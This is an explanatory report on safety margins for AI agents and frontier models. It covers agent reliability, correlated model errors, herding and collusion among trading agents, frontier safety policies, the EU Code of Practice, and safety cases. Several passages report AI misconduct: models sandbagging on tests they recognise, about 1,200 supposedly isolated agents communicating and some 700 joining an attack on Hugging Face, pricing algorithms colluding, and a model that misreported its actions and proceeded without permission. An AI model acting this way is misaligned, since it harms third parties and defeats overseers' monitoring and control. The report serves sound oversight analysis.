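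Trying again helps less than would be expected from the percentages because, as with the 27 student programs, hard cases stay hard on the next attempt. METR gives the example of GPT-5, an older OpenAI model, on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours. It always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every attempt had an independent 50 per cent chance of success, five failures in a row would happen only 3 per cent of the time. With GPT-5, they would happen on at least a third of the tasks.

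Newer evidence from real work points to much shorter tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents succeeded at the company's own research tasks. Their success rate rose from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. Naam calculates from company data that agents reach 80 per cent success on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He adjusted the OpenAI figure upward to account for ambiguous or impossible tasks and faulty tools. A logistic curve through OpenAI's two October rates would put 99 per cent success at tasks of under ten seconds. This extrapolates too far to be a usable estimate, but it shows how little these data support leaving an agent unchecked.

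How often a model succeeds depends on the type of work as well as its length. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs but 25 per cent at writing code for the systems that run its models. METR's tasks have clear instructions and results that a computer can check, which many real tasks lack. METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in November 2026 (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models were weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding. When METR asked them to design new tests for AI, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

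A low success rate is acceptable when someone can easily check the result and discard it. OpenAI's researchers, for example, can benefit from an agent that fails more than half the time. An agent that can delete data or send payments needs a much higher success rate, and shortening its tasks is an unreliable way to achieve that. Limiting what it may do without approval is more reliable because no one has to predict which tasks it will get wrong.

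### What standards accept as evidence

Existing standards for safety software do not fit learned models well. Under DO-178, the aviation software standard, developers trace the code to written requirements. A neural network recognises runways using numbers set during training, and no line of its code defines a runway. SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, published in 2021, reviewed the aviation standards and explained why manufacturers cannot reliably use them for AI.

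SAE International and EUROCAE, its European counterpart, have been working on a replacement since 2019. Their slides on *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) describe the replacement as guidelines for developing and assuring aircraft systems that use machine learning, and give June 2026 as the planned publication date. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), issued that month, still listed it under development. EUROCAE had scheduled a supporting report on reinforcement learning for June 2027.

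In 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency published guidance under which applicants should show that their data cover the intended operating conditions, that the model performs well on data it has not seen, and that small changes to its inputs do not change its output much. Randomized smoothing could help show the last of these. Aviation also has a standard for runtime assurance, ASTM F3269, under which the evidence is mainly about the monitor and the backup.

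The main document for road vehicles is ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024 as a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue before there is agreement on a full standard. It extends the approach of ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI. Developers who follow it present a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, supported by evidence that includes how they chose and checked their data, tested the model, and will monitor it in service. These activities are sensible, but as with DO-178, nobody has measured how much safety they add.

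In factories and chemical plants, the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 recommends against using AI to correct faults at its three stricter safety levels. A newer technical report, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), covers AI inside a safety function, AI used to design one, and conventional safety functions that protect people from equipment under AI control. The last arrangement is the easiest to justify because engineers can assess the conventional safety functions under IEC 61508. The report gives information but sets no requirements. ISO and IEC are preparing a more formal specification, TS 22440, in several parts. Part 3, which contains worked examples, was still a committee draft when voting on it closed in April 2026.

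## What happens when many AI agents act in the same system?

People who use many AI agents may count on them not to fail together. If one agent makes a mistake, another can catch it, and if one trading program sells, others may buy. This safety margin exists only if the agents are independent. They may react alike because they use the same model, or different models trained on much the same data. They may also affect each other in ways nobody planned, such as through market prices or messages between agents that were meant to work alone.

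### Do different models make the same mistakes?

In the 1986 experiment on program diversity, programs written separately often failed on the same inputs. Language models from different companies have a similar problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim and colleagues, 2025) covered more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice tests, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. On a question with four options, two models guessing at random among the three wrong ones would agree only a third of the time.

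Agreement on wrong answers was substantially higher between accurate models, and between models with the same developer or base architecture. A user who picks the two best models to get independent opinions may therefore get two with unusually similar errors. Kim and colleagues note that some wrong answers are closer to the truth than others, and better models may prefer those. This may explain part of the agreement.

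The agreement was even stronger in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026). When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent, but counting votes could not show which one. If 15 models were each right only 70 per cent of the time but failed independently, a majority would be right about 95 per cent of the time, so weak models in the group are not enough to explain the result.

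*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) gave 37 models more than 12,000 questions, most with ten options, and all the models failed on 160 of them. If the models had chosen wrong answers at random, about 23 per cent of them would have picked the most common one. On one question all 37 chose the same wrong answer, and on six others 36 did. But the models sometimes agreed because the question was flawed, so figures like these can overstate how often models share a real mistake.

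### One model checking another

Companies often use one model to check another's work. Suppose a model gets 10 per cent of four-option questions wrong, and a second model checks it by answering the same questions. A mistake gets through if both give the same wrong answer. If the checker also errs 10 per cent of the time, independently and at random, mistakes get through on about 0.33 per cent of questions.

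If the checker is instead wrong on 40 per cent of the questions that the first model gets wrong, and the two give the same wrong answer in 60 per cent of those cases, mistakes get through on 2.4 per cent of all questions, about seven times as many as before. The checker is still worth having because it catches about three-quarters of the mistakes, but anyone who multiplied the two error rates would expect it to catch nearly all of them.

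The checker may also favour models like itself. Goel and colleagues reported in 2025 that models acting as judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own. A different kind of check, such as running the code or looking up the statute, avoids much of this problem. The Colombian study likewise recommends better individual models, or giving a model reliable source texts, instead of polling several models.

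All these rates come from tests with a fixed list of answers. An agent chooses among many possible actions, so the rates don't measure how often two agents would take the same harmful action.

### Investors in a simulated fund

*Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) tested how AI investors behave when each one's best choice depends on what the others do. In the paper's game, several AI agents hold shares in a mutual fund, and each decides separately whether to sell them back to the fund (redeem them). Redeeming pays a small but certain amount. Staying can pay more, but an investor who stays may get nothing if the fund defaults.

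The best choice also depends on the fund's fundamentals, the underlying strength of its investments. Everyone should stay if they are strong and redeem if they are very weak. In between, each investor should do what the others do, because a fund that has to sell assets in a hurry leaves less for those who remain. In economic theory, this can end with either everyone staying or everyone redeeming.

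The experiment used two kinds of AI investor. One used Q-learning, in which a program tries actions repeatedly and keeps a running estimate of the reward from each. The other was a language model that read a description of the situation and reasoned about it.

When there was a risk of default, all the Q-learning investors redeemed, even if the fundamentals were strong. Anand and colleagues attribute this to the hot stove effect, named after a cat that burns itself on a hot stove and then avoids cold ones too. Suppose redeeming always pays 1, while staying has a 90% chance of paying 1.5 and a 10% chance of a default, which pays nothing. Staying is better because it pays 1.35 on average. But if the program moves its estimate halfway towards each new result, one default lowers an estimate of 1.5 for staying to 0.75, and the program starts redeeming. Redeeming gives it no new information about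 staying, so the low estimate persists.

Q-learning programs usually try other actions now and then, which could correct the estimate. But if the other investors have begun to redeem by the time a program tries staying again, staying may really pay less. All the investors end up worse off without having communicated, because they learned in the same way from similar bad experiences.

The language models never redeemed when the fundamentals were strong. They had not learned from repeated payoffs, so the risk of default did not lead them to redeem. When the fundamentals were intermediate, their choices were hard to predict. Identical models with identical instructions formed different expectations about what the others would do, and some redeemed while others stayed. As the fundamentals improved, more of them expected the others to stay.

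Anand and colleagues then gave each language model its own slightly inaccurate information about the fundamentals. This made the models' expectations more similar, and they took the same action. Economists had predicted this effect, because even imperfect information gives an investor a reason to expect one outcome over the other. The Q-learning investors did not respond to the information.

The game shows that these two methods can produce very different results in the same market, and it identifies a plausible cause for the runs. It cannot show how likely a run is in a real fund, where investors can buy, choose how much to sell, and override their software. Q-learning is also much simpler than most modern trading systems, and the language models' behaviour may depend on the wording of their instructions. For the same reasons, the game is weak evidence that language models would be safer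 than Q-learning in a real market.

### Could varied models steady markets?

A market needs traders who disagree, since every seller must find a buyer. If AI models vary enough, some will buy when prices fall while others sell. This variety could come from competing developers, or from firms that give the same model different data, goals and risk limits.

Suppose 100 funds hold a share, and bad news gives each a 30 per cent chance of selling. Other investors can absorb sales by up to 50 funds at once. If the funds decide independently, about 30 sell, and more than 50 almost never do. If they all follow one model that gives them the same answer, there is a 30 per cent chance that all 100 sell. The average number of funds selling is 30 in both cases, but the shared model makes it far more likely that sales will exceed what other investors can absorb.

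Some variety in the models funds use may not be enough to keep the number selling at once within the limit. If 50 funds share a model and the other 50 decide independently, then 30 per cent of the time all 50 that share the model sell together, and about 65 funds sell in total. If only 20 share it, about 44 sell on those occasions, which is usually within the limit. A regulator would therefore need to know how many funds share a model and how much they hold, as well as how many models are in use.

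The fund experiment gives this argument some support, because identical language models did not always act alike. But their disagreement did not clearly add stability, since investors who redeem can leave those who stay worse off. Giving each model its own information also made the models behave more alike, so different data do not guarantee different decisions. Accurate models also share errors, which is another reason to doubt the argument.

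Variety among agents probably helps, but it has to be measured by how much their decisions differ rather than by how many developers built them. Researchers have begun to study how to create it deliberately. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (2026) proposes a measure of how vulnerable AI-advised investors are to selling together and tests ways to reduce that vulnerability.

### Channels nobody planned

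Agents that start out independent can lose that independence once they influence each other. In August 2026, METR reported that about 1,200 OpenAI agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files during a test the month before, even though they were supposed to be isolated from each other. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

Isolating agents from one another limits how far one agent's bad idea can spread. Suppose each of 1,200 agents has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a harmful way to finish its task. If they are isolated, about one agent on average will do so. If they can communicate, there is a 70 per cent chance that at least one finds it, and the others may then copy it. If they always do, the average number of agents using it rises to about 840. A company prepared to stop only one or two misbehaving agents would have far too little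 safety margin.

Contact between agents also weakens the evidence from tests. When each agent's result is correlated with every other's to the same degree, a standard formula gives the number of independent results that would be about as informative:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × correlation)

With a correlation of only 0.01, results from 1,200 agents are about as informative as 92 independent results. If no agent fails, testers who assume independence would conclude with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is at most 1 in 400, whereas 92 independent results would support a limit of only about 1 in 30. This comparison is rough, but a large test can clearly be much less informative than it looks.

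Agents can influence each other without exchanging messages. In research on pricing algorithms cited by Anand and colleagues, programs learned to keep prices above the competitive level. Each program could see its rival's prices and learned that if it cut its own, the rival would cut too, so keeping prices high was more profitable for both. Engineers cannot block this channel as they could a message board, because a market needs prices to work.

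A person reading any one program's logs would see only that it set the price that earned the most. To detect the collusion, someone has to compare the programs' behaviour with what would happen in a competitive market, or test how each program responds when the other's price changes.

### What central bankers propose

Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, discussed both kinds of dependence at a conference in Sintra, Portugal, in June 2026. In *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026) warned that agents that respond similarly to the same triggers could amplify volatility when markets are under stress. The danger would be greater if the agents' objectives drifted from those their owners had set. She said trading firms still used autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk work such as research, but that this could change quickly.

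The Bank is working with Germany's central bank and an innovation centre of the Bank for International Settlements on simulations to find out which features of agents cause herding. Breeden suggested using this work to explore possible remedies, though she made no formal proposal. One would build public policy goals into the agents' objectives. Another would be a guardrail, similar to a circuit breaker or kill switch, that could limit or stop trading across the market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown.

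American exchanges already halt the whole stock market after a large fall, whatever caused it. An AI-specific halt could act before prices had moved far, but someone would have to decide within seconds that the models were faulty rather than reacting correctly to bad news. Stopping only one model's trades would also require knowing which firms used it, and could remove buyers along with sellers. These problems are a reason to test the idea in simulations first.

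Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, has put more emphasis on the firms that use AI. In a 2024 speech reported in Global Trading's *Monsters in the deep?*, he said that trading algorithms must have internal stop limits and human oversight, including a kill switch. He held managers responsible when a complex model causes harm that a simpler one would not have. *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*, by the reporter Les Commons, says that Hall told a parliamentary committee in October 2025 that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in markets at that time.

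By November 2026 he was warning that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of buyers and sellers, as Jakubowski (2026) reported in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*. He was describing what he thinks could happen, so the warning does not contradict what he said a year earlier. A kill switch at each firm would stop that firm's faulty agent, but it would do less to stop collusion, because agents can collude without any one of them looking faulty.

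Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, spoke in Milan on 16 November. EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026) reports his concern that traders might rely on a small group of models trained on overlapping data. They could then react alike to news, and a shared flaw or manipulated data could disrupt the market more widely. Like Breeden, he said that firms did not yet widely use generative AI for autonomous trading.

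Barr also warned that an agent could move a customer's bank deposits as soon as it detected a better interest rate or a sign that the bank was in trouble. Infobae's *Grandes bancos detectaron asistentes de IA que intentan operar en cuentas* (2026) quotes him, in Spanish, as saying that a run could unfold "in minutes" if many customers used similar agents. Even without such agents, Silicon Valley Bank's customers withdrew $42 billion, about a quarter of its deposits, in one day in March 2023.

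*AI agent bank runs possible but unlikely, experts say* (Crosman, 2026) reports that agents are unlikely to move everyone's deposits soon because of technical hurdles and depositors' inertia. Deposit insurance also gives most customers little reason to flee a failing bank, though it would not stop an agent from moving money to get a higher rate. But inertia is a weak safety margin, since an agent's purpose is to do things its owner would not get around to.

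According to Infobae, Barr called for strict authentication of agents, explicit consent for each action, technical limits on what agents can do, and rules that make them respect norms and values. Large banks already report that agents try to act in customers' accounts when the bank cannot verify that the customer agreed. Authentication would address that problem, but not a run by agents that do have permission. Requiring consent for each transfer would slow such a run, because customers would have to respond, but it would also remove much of the convenience of having an agent. Technical limits, such as a cap on how much an agent can move in an hour, could also slow a run. A bank would have to set the cap before trouble began, because suddenly restricting withdrawals gives customers and their agents another reason to leave.

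## What safety margins are set for the most capable AI models?

Companies that build the most capable AI models, often called frontier models, mostly decide how much protection a model needs by testing what it can do. They set capability thresholds, or levels of dangerous ability, such as being able to help a novice make a biological weapon. A model that reaches a threshold needs stronger safeguards, and a company without them is supposed to stop. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* traces such policies to 2023 and counts twelve.

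A safety margin here means stopping, or adding safeguards, before tests show that the model has reached the threshold. Developers need this margin because tests tend to understate what a model can do. Users may later find better instructions and tools than the testers used. Developers try to bring out a model's full ability before they measure it (elicitation), but they cannot know how much they have missed. Some models can also recognise a test and might deliberately do badly.

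The margin also has to cover progress between tests. Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, called for a test each time a model's effective compute (training computation, adjusted for more efficient methods) had grown fourfold, and for warning levels that left a sixfold buffer. If a dangerous ability appears at 600 units of effective compute, the warning should come at 100. A model tested at 99 units might avoid the warning, but its next test would come at 396, well short of 600.

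### Measure 4.1 of the EU Code of Practice

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning large-scale risks specific to such models. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that the Act is vague about what this involves. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives more detail, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed it.

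Measure 4.1 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires a company to define risk tiers for each systemic risk. The tiers must be measurable and based on capabilities, though a company may add other measures, such as a model's tendency to misbehave. At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached. A company may use other criteria for some risks, but it must use tiers for weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The company must describe the tiers in a framework that it confirms at least two weeks before the model goes on the market.

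The company then decides whether the risks are acceptable, "incorporating a safety margin". The margin must be appropriate for the risk and allow for limitations, changes and uncertainties in three areas.

| Area | Examples in the Code |
|---|---|
| Sources of risk | The model's capabilities improve after the assessment |
| Assessments | Tests fail to bring out the model's full ability, or similar assessments have been wrong before |
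| Safeguards | Someone gets round them, switches them off or subverts them |

If the risks are unacceptable, or soon will be, the company must act before it proceeds. It can restrict or withdraw the model and add safeguards, and it must then reassess the risks.

The Code leaves the most important choices to the company: the tiers, the tests, the acceptable level of risk and the size of the margin. It sets no minimum margin. Its glossary defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing the risk, which is too general to show whether a margin should be 5 points or 15. The company may also estimate the risk in words, such as "moderate", instead of numbers.

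But the company has to justify its choices in a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models. The report must include details of the margins and the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. Naming these conditions is valuable because it commits the company to a warning sign in advance. If a company writes that its justification fails once a model can hide its reasoning from monitors, it will be harder for the company to explain away a later discovery that its model can do this.

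### A model that scores 38 per cent

Suppose a company sets a threshold of 50 per cent success on a test of 100 hacking tasks, and its new model completes 38. The company knows from earlier models that better prompting and tools add 5 to 15 points, so the model would probably complete 43 to 53 tasks with them. To allow for a gain of 15 points, the company needs a margin of the same size, which means treating any score of 35 or more as having reached the threshold. The model's score is 12 points below the original threshold but 3 points above this lower limit.

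The middle of the range, 48 per cent, is below the 50 per cent threshold, so the model is probably not dangerous by the company's own definition. But with only 100 tasks, luck alone could move the score by 9 or 10 points either way. Combined with the uncertainty about prompting and tools, this means the model has a little over a one in three chance of being above the threshold. With 400 tasks and the same score, the chance would fall to about 28 per cent.

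The company can reduce the margin by testing better. Suppose it builds the better tools itself, the model then scores 44, and experts expect at most 4 more points. The model passes at 48, though the company would still need some allowance for luck and for progress before the next test. Aircraft makers similarly accept a small factor of safety and spend more on testing.

A large margin has a drawback too. A model that could never score above 43 per cent would get safeguards it did not need, and these might block legitimate security work. The calculation also depends on the assumption, usually based on expert judgement, that real attacks become much easier once a model scores 50 per cent on this test.

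### How three companies treat the uncertainty

Google DeepMind builds the margin into its tests. Under its Frontier Safety Framework, as revised in September 2025, the company defines "critical capability levels" and runs early-warning tests with a lower alert threshold, which is meant to trigger an alert before a model reaches the critical level. In 2025 Gemini 2.5 Pro crossed the alert threshold for one level of cyber capability. Google concluded that the model had not reached the critical level but that a later version might within months. This approach is the closest of the three to the margin in the example, though the company chooses how far below the critical level to set the alert threshold.

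OpenAI uses two capability thresholds, High and Critical. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains that a High capability could worsen existing routes to severe harm, while a Critical one could open unprecedented routes. According to the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently minimized the risks, and a model that reaches Critical also needs safeguards during development.

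OpenAI's safety margin consists mainly of applying safeguards before it is sure they are needed. In August 2026 it had only preliminary evidence that its Astra model might meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, but it applied its strictest security rules anyway and left many training and testing jobs paused until they complied. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that its new monitoring uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the models being monitored. However, the Preparedness Framework allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, so the margin could offer the least protection when the industry is moving fastest.

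In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections against weapons misuse because it could not rule out that the model needed them. Its policy at the time committed it to pause if it could not put the required safeguards in place. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped the commitment to pause even if competitors did not. It now publishes regular risk reports and a roadmap of safety goals.

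In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger thezvi relays criticism from Nathan Calvin, a campaigner for AI regulation, that Anthropic's new policy "abandons unilateral commitments to slow or stop". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered with a list of costly steps the company had taken for safety, including delaying a model called Mythos. In November 2026 the company took another such step, postponing pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, describes the step as a pause in releases. These decisions show that Anthropic is willing to slow down, but they don't replace a commitment to do so, because outsiders cannot predict when the company will slow down again.

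Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) also shows that a margin expressed in words is hard to judge. One of its main claims is that "unknown severe pervasive misalignment" is very unlikely. The term means a serious harmful tendency that runs through a model's behaviour and that Anthropic has missed. Four arguments support the claim: experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce bad behaviour, a review of the training actually used, and tests of the models themselves. Each argument on its own makes such misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

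Four moderately good arguments can add up to a strong one if they fail independently. If each would miss a serious problem 20 per cent of the time, all four would miss it 0.16 per cent of the time. But if a shared weakness defeats all four 5 per cent of the time, that figure rises to about 5 per cent, roughly 30 times as high. An obvious candidate for such a weakness is their dependence on Anthropic's ability to notice misbehaviour. All four probably depend on it to some extent, and the report lists among its limitations that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

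The August report also records changes to two thresholds, one for automating AI research and the other for new biological and chemical weapons. Companies have good reasons to revise thresholds as they learn more, but moving a threshold can use up a safety margin just as ignoring the threshold can. Readers therefore need to see the old and new wording side by side, with the reason for the change.

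Anthropic has done more to measure the third uncertainty in the Code, the strength of its safeguards. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes a goal, set in February 2026, of building an automated system that finds ways round the company's filters for biological and chemical weapons at least as well as the hundreds of people in its bug bounty programme. Anthropic says it met this goal in October, nearly three months early. The comparison is a useful benchmark, but it doesn't show how many flaws both missed.

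### Safety cases before training continues

Capability thresholds determine when a company needs safeguards, but not whether those safeguards are good enough. To assess that, several companies and researchers have turned to safety cases, a kind of structured argument that regulators of nuclear plants and self-driving cars also use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) presents them as one way for developers to explain why a model is safe enough to build or release.

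On 28 September 2026 OpenAI proposed requiring something similar earlier, during training. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). The documentation should cover how the company discourages bad behaviour and how it contains and monitors the model. The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines do not cover later use of the model, inside or outside the company.

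卜 describes the procedure in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. Someone outside the group that wrote the case writes a dissenting report that looks for flaws in it, and the training team must respond. Senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the heads of research and safety, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. If a new problem could invalidate the case, such as a gap in the containment, the company must start a plan to pause every affected run. A run also pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time.

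These rules avoid some of the mistakes in earlier failures. At Knight Capital, nobody acted on the emails that mentioned the error, whereas OpenAI's rule stops the system if nobody responds. Giving each reviewer a veto is also better than a majority vote, because adding the head of research, who may be under pressure to keep training, cannot make approval easier. However, the reviewers all work for the company and read the same evidence, so they may share its blind spots.

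OpenAI calls safety cases "an aspirational north star" and concedes that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unexpected complexity. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, also argue that frontier safety cases need to be rethought from their foundations. A safety case for training is especially hard to write, because the model at the end of the run differs from the one engineers assessed at the start. It has to rely more on containment, which engineers can test in advance, than on the model's good behaviour.

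OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that by 18 November the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to employee use, and another before public release. OpenAI relies most on containment during training, when it knows least about the model's behaviour, and has its strongest models try to break out of their restricted environments.

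A model can fail a review without reaching a new capability threshold. According to thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September because it was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done and more likely to go ahead with tasks without asking permission. A company that looked only at capabilities could have missed both problems.

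### The case for a numerical limit

None of the three companies sets a numerical limit on the chance that a model causes a catastrophe. Aviation regulators do set one, at one in a billion flight hours. *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), by Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung, argues for such limits in AI. A capability is only a stand-in for the harm it might lead to. Two companies can set the same capability threshold and accept very different risks, because one has better safeguards or more users. A risk limit would make companies state how much risk they think is acceptable, and the public could then debate it.

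They advised companies to use risk limits to help choose capability thresholds, and then to base decisions mainly on those thresholds, because estimates of AI risk are unreliable. They also thought that regulators had a better claim than companies to set the risk limits.

In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), the French non-profit SaferAI proposes that a company first state how much risk it will tolerate, then translate this into pairs of measurable conditions. For example, if a model scores above a certain level on a hacking test, the safeguards must stop at least a certain share of attempts to misuse it. Staff can check these conditions day to day without recalculating the risk, and anyone who doubts the conditions can compare them with the stated tolerance.

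The main objection is that nobody can estimate the probabilities. Airlines have decades of records of broken valves, whereas no frontier model has caused the kind of catastrophe these policies are meant to prevent. Attackers, unlike worn parts, adapt to safeguards, and a new model may behave unlike the last. A precise limit could even make matters worse if a company adjusted its assumptions until its estimate fell below the limit. Anthropic's researchers wrote in 2024 that a safety case should ideally put an upper bound on the probability of catastrophe, but that a mathematical guarantee was probably infeasible. They offered only sketches of the arguments such a case would need.

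Supporters reply that a company that calls a risk "low" has also estimated a probability, but less openly. This seems partly right. A number can be wrong, but people can examine its inputs and find the ones that matter most, whereas a word such as "unlikely" may mean 1 per cent to one reader and 20 per cent to another. The Code accepts either numbers or words, and allows a company to give a range, such as "X-Y%".

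The FAA also combines its numerical limit with other requirements, such as the ban on catastrophic single failures, so aviation depends less on the number than the comparison suggests. A numerical limit for AI could likewise be one requirement among several. It would still be much weaker than the FAA's, because engineers can measure many of the failure rates in an aircraft.

### What a risk estimate looks like

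In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025), Luca Righetti of the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford estimated the risk from a lone attacker with a science degree who tries to start an epidemic. His calculation combines how many people might try, how likely they are to make the pathogen, how likely it is to spread and how much harm would follow. He drew these inputs from past cases, comparable events and expert opinion.

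His central estimate is that if an AI model raised such people's chance of making a virus as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points, the yearly chance of an epidemic would rise from 0.15 to 1 per cent. The expected result is about 12,000 extra deaths a year, which implies roughly 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. The median answers from the experts and experienced forecasters he surveyed were similar, but individual answers varied widely.

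A separate survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, also in 2025, asked experts about the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median estimate was 0.3 per cent, rising to 1.5 per cent if AI models matched a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. The two results are close, but they concern different events, and the people who make such estimates may share assumptions.

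Suppose an estimate multiplies four inputs, each of which could be three times too high or too low. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the result could be about nine times too high or too low. Righetti's central estimate of the added risk is 0.85 percentage points a year, so errors of this size would give a range of about 0.09 to 7.7 points. These error sizes are invented for illustration. If one mistaken belief made all four inputs too high, or all four too low, the result could be wrong by a factor of 81.

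A regulator could still use such an estimate. If the limit were 0.1 points a year and the upper end of the range had to fall below it, the central estimate could be no more than about 0.011. Righetti's scenario would fail by a factor of nearly 80, so it would still fail if the range were somewhat wrong. The estimate would be of little use for a model with a central figure of 0.01, because small changes in the inputs would decide whether it passed. Numerical estimates are therefore more useful for identifying clearly unacceptable risks than for certifying that a model is safe.

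### Who can check a margin?

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint experts to test it, and order a company to restrict or withdraw it. It can also fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Following the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, whose drafting Samwald, Bengio and colleagues led, helps a company show that it complies. The Code states, however, that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Companies that have not signed the Code, such as Meta, must still obey the Act.

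The Code gives officials a reasonable chance of spotting a margin that is too small. For each relevant test, a company must explain how it brought out the model's abilities and supply at least five random samples of the results. An expert could see from these whether the model failed because a task was too hard or because it lacked an obvious tool. Companies must also give enough independent evaluators free access to the released model and to the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is similar to one already judged safe. The public sees much less, because companies publish summaries only when necessary to assess or reduce the risk, and they may remove sensitive details.

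When the Code came out, the chairs of the drafting groups recommended that the Commission's AI safety unit grow to 100 staff and said that the office lacked the capacity to follow developments at the frontier. Without enough staff to use its powers, a regulator may have to accept a company's own account of its safety margin.

Illinois requires frontier developers to undergo independent audits. An audit can establish whether a company ran the tests it promised and acted on the results. But if the auditor only checks whether the company followed its own framework, a company with a margin of 2 points can pass as easily as one with a margin of 15. The auditor needs authority to question the framework, or an outside standard to compare it with.

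Such a standard may come from the industry. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a standards body by early 2027, according to thezvi's post on GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI has also called for mandatory national rules based on capabilities (Lehane 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). Amodei wants companies to assess a frontier model's risks before they train it or use it internally, and he wants government agencies or licensed outsiders to test it. Regulators could then block a model whose risks they considered unacceptable. He also wants evaluators to work inside companies with access similar to an employee's, Mathur reports. This would help most with the margins that are hardest to see from outside, such as how much effort a company put into a test before recording a low score.

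At the end of November, OpenAI's leaders suggested shared limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before a model passed each limit. OpenAI would base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity figures are hard to compare between companies and don't reflect improvements from methods such as step-by-step reasoning. A limit based on perplexity would therefore need a margin for those improvements, just as the hacking test needed one for better tools. OpenAI calculates its published figures with internal code, so outsiders cannot yet verify them.
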